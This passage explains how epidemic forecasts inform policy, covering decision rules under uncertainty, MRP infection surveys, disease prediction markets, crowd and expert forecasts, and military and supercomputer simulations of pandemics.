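The models mostly ranked the options in this order, although their infection totals differed enormously. Shea and colleagues had not expected such agreement. But the options differ mainly in how long people stay away from work, and almost any model of an infection that spreads by contact will rank the longest closure first if the options are compared only on health over six months. Whether the extra closure is worth it is a harder question, and the answer depends on the disputed totals. On the median figures, waiting for the 5% mark instead of reopening two weeks after the peak prevents very roughly 290 infections per extra day of closure. Staying closed beyond the 5% mark prevents about 140 per extra day.

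The combined probabilities are more useful than the ranking because a planner can put them into the cost-loss rule. With 200 hospital beds, the county would have an 11% chance of needing more if workplaces stay closed and a 34% chance if they reopen two weeks after the peak. Given the costs in the surge-bed example, the county should prepare extra beds only in the second case. Relying on a single model would be riskier, since most of the individual models' forecasts included less than half of the uncertainty in the combined result.

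Shea and colleagues compared the projection for continued closure with 84 real counties of similar size that had kept stay-at-home orders. The real counties had a median of 48 deaths, against a projected 73, and the projected range was much wider than the real one. The match is reasonable but covers only one of the four options, so it cannot show that the ranking was right. The process was also slow, with final results ready in mid-July 2020 for a decision the imaginary county had to make on 15 May. Later projects were faster. The US Scenario Modeling Hub, which grew partly out of this work, produced emergency Omicron rounds about two weeks apart.

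Averaging with equal weights is one of several ways to treat uncertainty. In the working paper *Uncertainty and decision-making during a crisis* (2020, final version 2021), Berger, Berger and colleagues separate three kinds of uncertainty: chance within a model, disagreement across models, and the possibility that every available model is wrong in some way. They illustrate disagreement across models with a hypothetical choice about how long to close schools. In one model, children spread most of the infection, and the best closure lasts 20 weeks. In another, children hardly spread it, and schools should not close at all. In the third, closure helps at first but less and less over time, and 10 weeks is best.

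| Decision rule | Weeks of closure |
|---|---|
| Weight the models equally and take the average | 10 |
| Average, but give extra weight to bad outcomes | 12 |
| Consider several sets of weights and prepare for the least favourable | 13 |
| Prepare for the worst model | 20 |

A simple calculation gives the first answer. Suppose the weekly cost of closing schools rises steadily, reaching 10 units in the tenth week and 20 in the twentieth. Suppose also that the tenth week brings benefits of 20 units in the first model, none in the second and 10 in the third. The average benefit is 10 units, equal to that week's cost, so schools should reopen after the tenth week.

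The evidence is the same in every row, but the closure is twice as long in the bottom row as in the top one. Only the government's attitude to uncertainty differs, and scientists have no special authority over that. "Decision theory doesn't tell you how to make that tradeoff," Lars Peter Hansen, an economist who worked on the paper, told the University of Chicago (*How embracing uncertainty can help policymakers during a pandemic*). It can be used, though, to make a minister state which rule the government is following. A minister who claimed to be "following the science" by ordering a 20-week closure would then have to admit to having chosen the most cautious rule.

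### Planning on a reasonable worst case

Governments often plan for a "reasonable worst case", which is bad but still plausible. This makes most sense when preparation costs little compared with the possible loss. Early in an outbreak nobody can say whether the risk is 10% or 40%, but both justify action if the threshold is 2%. Hadley, Challenor and colleagues add, in *Challenges on the interaction of models and policy for pandemic control*, that delay can make an epidemic more disruptive and more expensive to control. They want governments to agree before an outbreak on what would trigger action, since there may be no time once it starts. They also warn that successful preparation tends to look like waste, because the disaster it was meant for never arrives. A minister who expects to be blamed for waste will prepare too little.

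A worst-case rule ignores probability. In the surge-bed example, the worst outcome is a loss of $8 million without the beds and a cost of $1 million with them, so a planner following the rule would prepare even if the chance of a wave were 1% and the beds averted only $80,000 of losses on average. Modellers can also make a scenario far less likely than it sounds by combining pessimistic assumptions. If three independent inputs each have a one-in-ten chance of being as bad as assumed, all three will be that bad one time in a thousand. A minister cannot tell from the label "reasonable" how likely such a scenario is.

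The rule is least helpful when the precaution could itself do great harm. *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* (2020) treats pandemic policy as a choice between actions whose results depend on facts that are still unknown. Extra beds are a fairly safe choice in most of the possible situations. A year of closed schools might prevent a catastrophe, or it might cause serious damage for little benefit. A government that plans for the worst epidemic but assumes only average harm from closure has not prepared for the worst. A worst case from an infection model can leave out the harm from closure, because these models usually include only the harms of infection.

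### The harms that infection models leave out

Learning loss is the best measured of the omitted harms. A 2021 study by Per Engzell and colleagues compared Dutch primary pupils' test results before and after the eight-week school closure of spring 2020. The pupils had made little or no progress at home, and the loss was up to 60% larger among children of less-educated parents. Many other countries probably did worse, because the Netherlands had excellent internet access and a short closure.

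Berger and colleagues list other harms of closures, including lost jobs, domestic abuse, poorer mental health and nurses having to stay at home with their children. But some of what models omit could favour restrictions. Yang and colleagues cite reports that surges of Covid-19 patients disrupted cancer care in Britain and bowel surgery in Italy. An infection model that counts only Covid-19 deaths also leaves out these patients, and an earlier lockdown might have helped them.

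Shea and colleagues' only economic measure was the number of days workplaces were closed, which they describe as coarse and incomplete. It counts a closed bar the same as a closed car factory, and it omits losses at shops that are open but whose customers are too frightened to come.

Economists began to fill this gap in 2020 by adding work and spending to the SIR model. In *The Macroeconomics of Epidemics*, Martin Eichenbaum, Sergio Rebelo and Mathias Trabandt let people choose how much to work and shop, knowing that both could infect them. People cut back even without a government order, which slows the epidemic and causes a recession. They cut back too little, because infected people ignore the risk to others. In the main version of the model, the best containment policy deepens the recession and saves about half a million American lives. Which policy is best depends on the value placed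 on a life, which the researchers had to choose. *Epidemic responses under uncertainty* examines how forcefully a government should react when it is unsure of the death rate and the rate of spread, and notes that new variants and vaccines kept renewing that uncertainty.

In 2022 David Haw and colleagues, mostly at Imperial College London, published a more detailed model called DAEDALUS. It combines a transmission model with data on 63 sectors of the British economy to find the closures that preserve the most output without overfilling hospitals. Sectors that produce a lot and spread little infection stay open. The researchers estimated that this would be worth at least £161 billion more over six months than closing all non-essential activity. The Treasury's chief economic adviser had considered such a combined model unworkable. DAEDALUS shows that one can be built, but its accuracy hasn't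 been shown because no government has followed its plan. An error in estimating how much infection spreads in restaurants or offices would lead to closing the wrong sectors.

Some important consequences of pandemic policy have no monetary price. *A risk-based decision framework for policy analysis of societal pandemic effects* argues that Covid-19 policy left many risks and preferences unmodelled, and that officials often excused this by pointing to uncertain data. It proposes asking different groups how much they care about each consequence and accepting imprecise answers. People could then at least debate a choice like Austin's tenfold penalty.

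### Forecasting well and choosing well

Even a model that includes all these harms could forecast well but be a poor guide to choosing policies. Memon, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Toward World Models for Epidemiology*, write that "forecast skill is not the same as policy usefulness". A forecast extends recent trends, and it can be accurate for a few weeks even if the model is wrong about what drives them. If a minister then uses the model to predict the effect of a new measure, the result depends on assumptions about behaviour that those forecasts did not test.

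A model fitted to misleading data can forecast cases well and still misjudge a policy. Memon and colleagues cite a study in Kenya in which 12% of people said they did not wear masks, while observers saw almost 90% without one. A model fitted to the survey could still forecast next week's cases well, because the trend in cases already reflects how many people actually wear masks. But it would greatly overestimate mask-wearing, and so would show very little benefit from a campaign to promote masks.

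Memon and colleagues want modellers to build simulators that separate the true epidemic from the reported one and account for how people react to policy. They tried the idea with two language models that proposed measures for every American state over six weeks from September 2022, and a third, trained on Covid-19 records, that predicted hospital admissions. Admissions fell by 37% under the measures states actually took. The predicted falls were 39% and 47% under the proposals, and up to 49% after the system refined them using the third model's predictions.

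These gains exist only inside the simulator, and the paper's own argument is the best reason to doubt them. The researchers trained the simulator to predict whether the next week's admissions would rise or fall, which is a forecasting task. The test does not show that the simulator can predict how a mask rule or a school closure affects infections. A system that searches for the policies with the best simulated results will also favor policies that look good because of the simulator's errors. Those results cover only six weeks of hospital admissions, so they omit any schooling or wages lost under a stricter rule.

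## Election forecasting methods tried on epidemics

Election forecasters adjust polls to account for the kinds of people who rarely answer, then average many polls into one estimate. Elections can also be predicted using betting markets or people with good forecasting records. Researchers have tried all of these methods on epidemics. Forecast hubs average models much as election websites average polls. Among the other methods, survey sampling has helped most, because it reveals infections that official counts miss. Small groups of people have forecast case numbers about as well as models have, but betting markets have a weak record so far.

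### Polling for infections

Official counts mostly include people who felt ill and sought a test. A pollster would instead choose people at random and test them whether or not they had symptoms. Britain ran two large surveys this way. *The real-time infection hospitalisation and fatality risk across the COVID-19 pandemic* describes REACT-1, which Imperial College London ran with the polling company Ipsos MORI from May 2020 to March 2022. In each round, they wrote to a random sample of NHS patients and aimed to collect swabs from 95,000 to 175,000 people. The Office for National Statistics ran the other survey, which sampled households at random. Its target for October 2020 was to test 150,000 people in England every two weeks, according to *An analysis of 45 large-scale wastewater sites in England*.

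Election polls can use samples of about 1,000 people because each main party usually has a large share of the vote. Infections are much rarer. In England the share of people who would test positive fell to 0.09% in the spring of 2021, when a survey of 1,000 people would have found nobody infected about 40% of the time.

Inviting people at random does not produce a random sample, because many refuse. *Improving the representativeness of UK's national COVID-19 Infection Survey through spatio-temporal regression* (Pouwels, Eyre and colleagues, 2024) reports that 93% of the household survey's participants in England had had a Covid-19 vaccine by May 2022, compared with 75% of the population. The researchers corrected for this with multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Thomas Little developed in the 1990s to estimate opinion in each American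 state from national polls. In 2012 Gelman and others used MRP on a poll of Xbox players about the presidential election. The respondents were 93% male and 65% under 30, but the adjusted estimates were in line with those of leading poll analysts.

Poststratification is the simpler half of the method. The analyst sorts the population into groups, estimates the rate in each group, and weights each rate by the group's true size:

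```
estimate = Σ (people in group × rate in group) / total population
```

The example below uses the real shares of vaccinated people, with invented rates of infection and of antibodies.

| | Share of survey | Share of population | Infected | With antibodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 93% | 75% | 6% | 80% |
| Unvaccinated | 7% | 25% | 8% | 30% |
| Average in the survey | | | 6.1% | 76.5% |
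| Reweighted average | | | 6.5% | 67.5% |

The survey's share of vaccinated people is 18 percentage points too high, so each average is off by 18% of the difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Infection rates differ by only 2 points between the two groups, so the survey's estimate is off by about 0.4 points. Antibody rates differ by 50 points, so the survey overestimates the overall rate by 9 points.

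The real survey showed the same pattern. Leaving vaccination out of the adjustment, as the official estimates did during the pandemic, lowered the estimated infection rate by at most 0.35 percentage points, from 6.57% to 6.22%. But it raised the estimated share of people with a protective level of antibodies by 5.2 points on average. In Newham, a poor and ethnically diverse part of London, the estimated share for one week of July 2021 was 76% without adjusting for vaccination and 55% with it. An official relying on the 76% figure could easily have decided that Newham needed no extra vaccination campaign.

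The regression half of MRP estimates infection rates in groups too small to measure directly. Pouwels and colleagues divided England's population into about 25,500 groups by 116 areas, eleven age bands, sex, five ethnic categories and vaccination status. The survey averaged about 88,000 tests a week, or between three and four per group. If one of four people in a group tests positive, 25% is a useless estimate of that group's infection rate. The regression pulls the estimate towards the rates among people who share the group's age, ethnicity or area, and those in neighbouring areas and adjacent weeks.

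Pouwels and colleagues also used the survey to examine why some places kept reporting high case numbers. Case counts alone could not show whether these places had more infections or just more people willing to take tests. Survey participants took their tests on a fixed schedule, and Kirklees and Rochdale, in the north of England, were still very probably among the ten worst areas in more than a quarter of the weeks.

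MRP fails if people who refuse a survey differ from those who take part in ways that the groups do not capture. This happened to American pollsters in 2020, when polls had their largest error in the national presidential vote for 40 years despite careful weighting. It also happened to the US Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, cited by Pouwels and colleagues, which overestimated first-dose vaccination by 14 points in May 2021 after adjusting for age, gender, education and ethnicity. People who avoid infection surveys may well also take more risks with infection, and reweighting by age or area would not reveal that.

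Surveys can also collect data on behaviour, which theorists consider the hardest part of an epidemic to predict. Rosenfeld and Tibshirani describe a daily questionnaire that their group ran with Facebook in the United States, while the University of Maryland ran a version in over 100 countries and territories. Participants reported symptoms, attitudes and precautions, some of which no public record covers. People's accounts of their own behaviour can be badly wrong, as the Kenyan study of masks found, but a consistent bias matters less when forecasters mainly want to know whether precautions are increasing.

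A survey of infections provides a nowcast, an estimate of current infections, so an epidemic forecaster still has to estimate how fast they will grow. A poll taken the day before an election also measures only the present, but it can serve as a forecast because opinion seldom moves much overnight.

### From election markets to influenza markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as $1, if an event happens. A price of 43 cents implies that traders put the probability at about 43%. Economists at the University of Iowa opened one of the first in 1988, for the presidential election between George Bush and Michael Dukakis, and began working with the physician Philip Polgreen in 2003 to try the idea on disease (Scientific American's *Bear market for swine flu* (2009)). By then the election markets had proved accurate. In *A Proposal for the Use of Prediction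 Markets to Forecast Influenza Activity*, Polgreen, Diekema and colleagues report that prices on the eve of American presidential elections missed candidates' vote shares by an average of only 1.37 points. They hoped that a market would pool what nurses, pharmacists and laboratory staff each notice about influenza.

The Iowa team invited 52 health workers to a trial in January 2004. Traders bet on which of five levels of influenza activity, from none to widespread, CDC would report for Iowa in a given week. The highest-priced level was right in 19 of 21 cases. This is less impressive than it looks, because 12 of the 21 predictions were for two weeks late in the season with no activity.

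The market ran for a full season in 2004–05. According to MDedge's *Market Concepts Used To Predict Flu Activity*, each of 61 traders received 100 "flu dollars", which the organisers later exchanged for educational grants at a dollar each. The most successful trader made $213. Polgreen told a conference that forecasts made two to three weeks ahead had been right 80% of the time. The accuracy published in *Use of prediction markets to forecast infectious disease activity*, by Polgreen, Nelson and Neumann, was much lower. According to the summary in CIDRAP News' *Iowa group bets on market to predict pandemics* (2007), the market was right 71% of the time by the end of the target week and 50% one week ahead. Historical averages would have been right 36% of the time.

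The first of those results is a nowcast, though a useful one, since CDC published its figure a week later. The second beats the historical average, but that is easy to beat, and the hubs' baseline of "same as last week" would be a fairer test. Later studies leave the same doubt. Tung, Chou and Lin (2015), in *Using prediction markets of market scoring rule to forecast infectious diseases*, ran markets in which medical professionals in Taiwan forecast influenza, enterovirus and dengue fever. The markets were more accurate than the historical average in 701 of 1,085 cases. Ho, Polgreen and Prendergast (2016), in *Prediction Market for Disease Surveillance*, report high accuracy up to four weeks ahead in three American states between 2008 and 2010.

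In 2007 the Iowa team opened a market on avian influenza, with a $245,685 grant and plans to recruit at least 100 experts. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, told CIDRAP News, "Having 100 people predict what they don't know doesn't add any more precision." His objection is strong for a pandemic that has not begun. A nurse in Iowa may see influenza patients before CDC counts them, but nobody has private information about when a bird virus will start to spread between people.

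### Betting on disease in 2026

Commercial betting sites now offer markets on disease, which allow a better test. In *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, Dudley and Magdaleno (2026) scored 16 weekly Polymarket markets on American influenza admissions. The markets ranked between about the 14th and 23rd percentile of the models in CDC's FluSight project, and the FluSight ensemble beat them on every score. The best mixture of ensemble and market gave the market no weight on two of three scores and 18% on the third, where the gain was negligible. For measles, a standard statistical formula that used only past case counts beat the markets in every month tested.

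Dudley and Magdaleno say that their method favoured the markets, because late prices could reflect news that the models did not have. But they averaged prices over each market's whole life, which may include early prices set with less information than the models had. The test also covers only one site and one season. Their evidence of careless pricing is stronger. The influenza markets were on cumulative admissions, which cannot fall, yet prices in the first market put 7.8% of the probability on totals below the number already recorded. Informed traders could have bet against those outcomes at no risk, but few seem to have been in the market. A typical week's influenza market attracted $15,000 to $25,000 in trades, compared with about $3.7 billion for the 2024 presidential election.

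A month earlier, Semafor's *Prediction markets help disease tracking* had repeated New Scientist's report that markets often outperform epidemiological models. The influenza and measles scores are evidence against this as a general rule, though it may be true of particular questions.

Traders also bet on the 2026 Ebola outbreak. *Public Health*, a list of contracts from the cryptocurrency company Solflare, includes one on which countries would report a case that year. Its prices implied a 69% chance for South Sudan and 58% for Burundi, on about $230,000 of trades. One set of prices is far too little to judge accuracy. Forecasts by country are also much less specific than those of Google's system, which had tried to predict which health zones within the Congo the virus would reach next.

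Bets on hantavirus, which had broken out on a cruise ship, attracted far more money. According to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, traders exchanged about $14 million of shares in whether WHO would declare a hantavirus pandemic in 2026. The implied probability fell from 19% when news of the outbreak broke in early May to 5% by 1 June. Even 5% may have been too high, but a trader who thought so had to tie up 95 cents until the end of the year to gain five cents. Bill Hanage, an epidemiologist at Harvard, told the magazine that such bets "tell you something about how the public feels".

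Larger markets would probably be more accurate but would bring other problems. EconoTimes' *Kalshi and Polymarket Add U.S. Measles Contracts as Health Markets Expand* (2026) reports concern about confidential information in a pilot market on drug trials. Officials who see measles counts before publication could similarly profit by trading on them. Dudley and Magdaleno add that a health agency that cultivated these markets would be promoting gambling and drawing experts away from improving the data.

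### People against models

Researchers can also ask people for forecasts directly, without having them bet. Farrow, Brooks and colleagues (2017), in *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting*, built Epicast, a website that showed volunteers the current season's influenza curve so far, along with past seasons and news headlines. Volunteers drew the rest of the curve with a mouse, and the system took the median of their drawings. An average of 16 people took part each week in 2014–15 and 12 in 2015–16.

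One week ahead, Epicast's median forecast was within 10% of the true value almost half the time, and four weeks ahead about a quarter of the time. For these short-term predictions, it was closer than each of four statistical systems more than half the time, and Epicast was among the winners of CDC's contest in both seasons. The statistical systems assigned better probabilities to the height and week of the peak. Epicast had to infer its uncertainty from how much the participants' drawings differed. If everyone thinks there is a 60% chance that next week will resemble this week, everyone draws the same flat line, and the system wrongly treats that outcome as nearly certain.

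Epicast did less well with chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that was new to the Americas in 2014. Twelve experts predicted cumulative cases in 55 countries and territories. Fewer than a third of their one-week-ahead predictions were within 10% of the true number, and over half of their ten-week-ahead predictions were off by more than 50%. Farrow and colleagues concluded that the method suits diseases that return regularly and have long records and prompt data. Statistical models also work best for these diseases.

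*Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct comparison. For 21 weeks from October 2020, volunteers forecast cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead, giving a median and a range of uncertainty. The researchers averaged these forecasts and submitted the result to the German and Polish forecast hub by the same deadline as the models. The table shows weighted interval scores for forecasts two weeks ahead, relative to an ensemble of the hub's other models. Lower scores are better.

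| | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Crowd | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Model that assumes Rt will not change | 1.40 | – |

People probably did better at forecasting cases because they could expect a lockdown or a holiday to change the trend. This helps less with forecasting deaths, which mostly follow from earlier infections.

A typical "crowd" forecast combined only six people's predictions. Most of the 32 participants dropped out after one submission, and the only two who took part every week were co-authors. Many of the others worked at LSHTM's modelling centre. The study therefore compares modellers' judgement with models, and provides little evidence about the general public. However, according to *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, a British follow-up also found that people did better than models at forecasting cases and worse at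 forecasting deaths. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* cites an American study by Thomas McAndrew and colleagues in which people matched the models on cases and did worse on deaths.

### Long-range guesses in spring 2020

Relying on human judgement is most tempting at the start of a pandemic, when models have little data. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020. Each person predicted four numbers for the end of the year and, for each, gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. The table shows the three predictions about the UK.

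| | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts' ranges that were right | Public's ranges that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| Infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

The experts did better on every question but were still much too confident. They did best on the fatality rate, but the figure used to score their answers was itself an Imperial College estimate. Many of them had presumably read Imperial's Report 9, which assumed 9 deaths per 1,000, so the agreement may partly reflect a shared source. The researchers recruited the experts on social media, and the group included 65 statisticians but only 19 epidemiologists. Recchia and colleagues mention an even worse set of guesses from Germany, where the public was asked in mid-March to predict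 the number of deaths by the end of the year. Deaths passed the median prediction within 16 days.

McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, got more useful answers from a narrower group, American specialists in infectious disease modelling. They surveyed the specialists 13 times between February and May 2020, with about 19 taking part each week, and sent the results to state and federal health agencies. The first surveys came before any large modelling project had published forecasts for the United States.

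The specialists' combined central prediction of American deaths by the end of 2020 ranged from about 150,000 to just over 250,000, depending on the survey. The actual count was 336,802, which was higher than all five predictions but inside every interval. On 16 March, when American officials had recorded only about a hundred deaths, the group gave a 45% probability to more than 250,000. For cases at the end of each week, the specialists' median was 51% too low on average in the first four surveys and close to the truth after that. The 90% intervals contained the actual number of cases all 13 times.

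Much of the difference from the British survey comes from averaging the specialists' probabilities, which keeps the combined range wide where they disagree, as in the US Scenario Modeling Hub. But such a range can be too wide to plan with. The 16 March interval for deaths started at 6,000, fewer than in a mild influenza season. A government could use the 45% in the cost-loss rule more easily than it could use the interval.

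Election and geopolitical forecasters often try to improve a group's forecasts by giving more weight to people with good records. Farrow and colleagues tried this with Epicast and found only a small gain that could have been luck. They also point out that clinics revise influenza data for months, so nobody knows for certain who forecast well until the season is over.

### An infection model of elections

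The exchange has also gone the other way. In a 2020 paper, *Forecasting elections using compartmental models of infection*, Alexandria Volkening and colleagues treated support for each American party as a separate infection. Undecided voters are the susceptible group. They can "catch" a Democratic or Republican preference from people who hold it, including people in other states, and can later lose it and become undecided again. For one state on its own, with U, D and R as the undecided, Democratic and Republican shares, the Democratic equation is

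```
dD/dt = β·U·D − γ·D
```

and the Republican one has the same form with its own β and γ. Volkening and colleagues estimated these rates from polls. Applied afterwards to the 2012 and 2016 races for president, senator and governor, the model did about as well as popular forecasters.

This is weak evidence that political opinion spreads like a virus, because the polls supply most of the information. Any reasonable model that follows the polls and links similar states should do fairly well. The result does show that a crude compartmental model is good enough when it has frequent direct measurements and a fixed end date, so the equations were not what made epidemics hard to forecast.

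### How the two problems differ

| | Elections | Epidemics |
|---|---|---|
| Date of outcome | Usually known months ahead | Start, peak and end all unknown |
| Data | Polls of what people intend, then an exact count | Late and revised counts that miss many infections |
| Past cases | Few national elections, but many local races | Many influenza seasons, but few pandemics |
| Effect of the forecast | Probably a small change in turnout | Possibly a large change in infections |

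An election has a known date, so forecasting it becomes easier each week as less time remains for opinion to change. The date of an epidemic's peak is not known in advance. Election results also fall within a much narrower range. In a two-party national race, a forecaster who always predicts 50% will seldom be wrong by more than ten points, but a slight error in an epidemic's growth rate can make a three-month forecast too low by a factor of six.

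Forecasts can change people's behavior in elections as well as epidemics. Experiments by Sean Westwood and colleagues, published in 2020, suggest that a high probability of victory makes some people less likely to vote. If supporters of both candidates stay home, their absences partly cancel out. But when an alarming epidemic forecast frightens people into taking precautions, nearly all of the effect is to reduce infections.

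Epidemic forecasters can find out much sooner than election forecasters that a method does not work. A presidential forecaster gets one national result every four years, while a FluSight team gets scores from every state each week of the winter. In a new pandemic, though, it takes months to collect enough scores to judge a method, and by then the first wave may be over.

### People and money

Nobody seems to have published the number of election forecasters or their total budget, so any estimate of what they could contribute to public health is a guess. The modelling teams are small. FiveThirtyEight, the best-known American site, had about 15 employees when ABC News closed it in March 2025. A dozen sites of that size would employ 180 people, many of them writers and editors, whereas more than 90 groups contributed to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Election modellers could not add a large workforce,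 but they could contribute useful experience of combining bad polls and explaining probabilities to the public.

The $3.7 billion in election markets is the value of all trades, not a budget. The same dollar counts each time it changes hands, traders' winnings come from other traders' losses, and none of the money is available to hire epidemiologists. CDC's national network for outbreak forecasting, which started in 2023 with $262.5 million for five years, has far more money to spend.

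Human forecasts cost little, but it was hard to keep people making them. If all 61 traders in the Iowa influenza market collected their grants, the total was about $6,100 for the season. Farrow and colleagues emailed personal links, reduced each forecast to one drag and one click, and published a leader board, yet still struggled to keep a dozen or so volunteers through the winter.

Polling companies can help much more, because they already have staff and procedures for contacting large random samples. Infection surveys also need swabs, couriers and laboratories, which make each response far more expensive than an answer about voting. A government that wanted such a survey in the first weeks of a pandemic would have to sign the contracts beforehand. REACT-1 began sampling in May 2020, more than a month after England's first lockdown started.

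## Military simulation, supercomputers and war games applied to epidemics

Unlike election forecasters, defence departments and weapons laboratories have plenty of staff and money to spare for epidemiology, along with some of the world's largest computers. Since 2000 they have given epidemiologists software, access to computers and prize money, and governments have adopted the military's war games to rehearse for pandemics. The technical transfers mostly worked, but they improved forecasting less than the scale of the equipment suggests, because epidemic modellers usually run short of data before computing power.

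### From traffic jams to smallpox

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons, based its first large epidemic simulator on urban planning software. The software, TRANSIMS, simulated the daily trips of everyone in a city so that planners could see how a new road would affect traffic. It tracked who was in which building at what time, which is most of what a modeller needs to work out who could infect whom. In 2000 a Los Alamos team began adding disease to the program and called the result EpiSims, later spelled EpiSimS.

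Stroud, Del Valle and colleagues (2007), in *Spatial Dynamics of Pandemic Influenza in a Massive Artificial Society*, describe a version covering six counties of southern California. It has 18.8 million artificial people, living in households that match the census neighbourhood by neighbourhood. Each household follows the diary of a real one of similar make-up, taken from a national travel survey. The program then picks a workplace or school for each person, favouring large and nearby ones, and divides every building into homes, classrooms or workgroups. Only people in the same group at the same time can infect each other, and the risk rises with the time they spend together. A simple rule of this kind is

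```
chance of infection = 1 − (1 − q)^t
```

where q is the risk per hour and t is the number of hours. If q is 1%, two people who share a home for 12 hours have an 11.4% chance of passing on the infection. But Stroud and colleagues acknowledge that EpiSimS treats people asleep in separate bedrooms as if they were in contact. If eight of the 12 hours are like that, the real exposure is four hours and the risk is 3.9%. The program allows users to correct for this, but nobody had the data to say by how much.

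The problem affects Stroud and colleagues' main result, that neighbourhoods with larger households would have worse outbreaks. They defend the result by pointing out that the share of infections caught at home roughly agrees with the share in other simulations. The result is plausible, but agreement with other simulations is weaker support than agreement with a survey of real infections would be.

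The team had first used the simulator for smallpox. After 2001, American officials wanted to know whether an attack would require vaccinating a whole city. *If Smallpox Strikes Portland*, published in Scientific American, describes how the team infected 1,200 of the 1.6 million simulated residents of Portland, Oregon, and compared mass vaccination with tracing and vaccinating the contacts of each case. The team started each response four, seven or ten days after the first victims became known. How quickly sick people withdrew to their homes mattered most, followed by how long officials took to respond. The choice between the two strategies made little difference, so the team concluded that a fast response would make mass vaccination unnecessary.

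That was useful advice, since the smallpox vaccine can itself cause serious illness, but it has not been tested in an outbreak. Travel surveys show where healthy people go, but they do not record the most influential input, which was how soon sick people stop going there.

### A weapons code for pandemic influenza

A second Los Alamos simulator had a closer military connection. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Supercomputer Thwarts Flu*, it ran on SPaSM, a platform for simulating atoms that the laboratory had developed for the nuclear weapons programme. The abstract of a talk, *Large-scale agent-based epidemiological modeling*, compares a pandemic to a shock wave in a metal. Atoms in a metal interact mainly with their immediate neighbours, and many such interactions combine to produce a shock wave, just as many contacts between individuals combine to produce a pandemic.

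Germann, Kadau and colleagues (2006), in *Mitigation strategies for pandemic influenza in the United States*, used this simulator to model a new influenza virus with an R0 between 1.6 and 2.4 spreading through a simulated US population of 281 million. Restricting travel after the outbreak was detected delayed the epidemic slightly but did not change how many people fell ill. If R0 was below 1.9, rapid vaccination could keep illness below 10% of the population even with a poorly matched vaccine, particularly if children were vaccinated first. Several million courses of antiviral drugs might also contain an outbreak with a low R0, provided health workers could trace contacts and deliver the drugs fast enough. At higher values of R0, no single measure was sufficient.

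The simulation built the whole country's population from 140,500 copies of the same community of 2,000 people. Because every copy had the same mix of household sizes, the model could not have shown the local differences that Stroud and colleagues found in California.

*Effective, Robust Design of Community Mitigation for Pandemic Influenza* reports that simulation studies, large and small, underpin the US government's guidance on limiting an influenza pandemic before a vaccine is ready. But the most hopeful simulation results from 2006 depended on vaccines and antiviral drugs, and in March 2020 doctors had neither for Covid-19. Later estimates put that virus's R0 in Britain at 2.8 to 3, above the range Germann and colleagues had tested.

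Weapons software was convenient for this research but not necessary, since Imperial's CovidSim simulated a national population without it. When Los Alamos forecasters joined the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in 2020, they entered a statistical model of how fast cases were growing instead of either of the laboratory's big simulators. The US Army engineers' research centre entered an SEIR-type compartmental model with extra groups for unreported infections and isolated patients. Both organisations had access to supercomputers but chose small models for forecasting the next few weeks.

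### The supercomputing consortium of 2020

The largest loan of computers came at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. *The Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) describes how IBM, the White House, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation set up a single place where researchers could apply for free supercomputer time. The founders agreed the plan in about a week, without formal contracts. The first application arrived on 24 March 2020, and the first project started two days later.

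The consortium grew to 43 members, including the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Together they offered more than 600 petaflops, or 600 million billion calculations a second, and supported over 115 projects. Most of the early users studied the virus itself or searched for drugs, because researchers in those fields already had experience with supercomputers. One team simulated air flow through a ventilator shared by several patients. Another ran a transmission model for California's counties, and the state's health department published the model's forecasts of hospital beds, intensive care and deaths.

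Brase and colleagues, who helped to run the consortium, call its direct and near-term impact on the pandemic "mixed". The projects closest to patients were the least successful. They attribute this partly to the medical teams' inexperience with large computers, and also to restrictions on patient data and a lack of links to the people fighting the epidemic. They think the computers could have been much more useful for epidemiology if the consortium had worked with CDC and other health agencies from the start. The organisers assembled a worldwide computing service in a week, but they could not arrange access to hospital records as quickly, because it depended on privacy rules and on agreements that nobody had negotiated beforehand.

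The White House's *National Strategic Computing Reserve Blueprint* (2021) proposed making the arrangement permanent, so that a future government could call up computers and experts in an emergency. Brase and colleagues compare the idea to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which airlines commit aircraft that the military can use in a crisis. They want the agreements signed in advance and tested in regular exercises. *A National Strategic Computing Reserve to Aid Disaster Response* (2025), from IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, summarises a tabletop exercise in which experts discussed how to share out federal computers in two imaginary disasters.

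### How much computing does an epidemic model need?

CityCOVID, an unusually detailed agent-based model of Chicago, follows 2.7 million people through 1.2 million places, including homes, workplaces, schools and gyms. Murgai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *ABM-UDE*, cite a figure of about 100 processor-hours for one 70-day run. The true figure may be lower, since *Bayesian calibration of stochastic agent based model via random forest* (2024) reports that fitting the model took just over 32,000 runs and 420,000 core-hours on a supercomputer, or about 13 core-hours per run.

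Even at the higher figure, a thousand runs need 100,000 core-hours, which would cost $5,000 at a rental price of five cents per core-hour. The consortium's members had more than 6.8 million cores, which in principle could have done the work in under a minute. Newer programs are far more efficient. Murgai and colleagues describe one, Loimos, that simulated 200 days of an outbreak among 35 million Californians in 42 seconds on 4,096 cores. A thousand such runs would take about twelve hours on the same machine.

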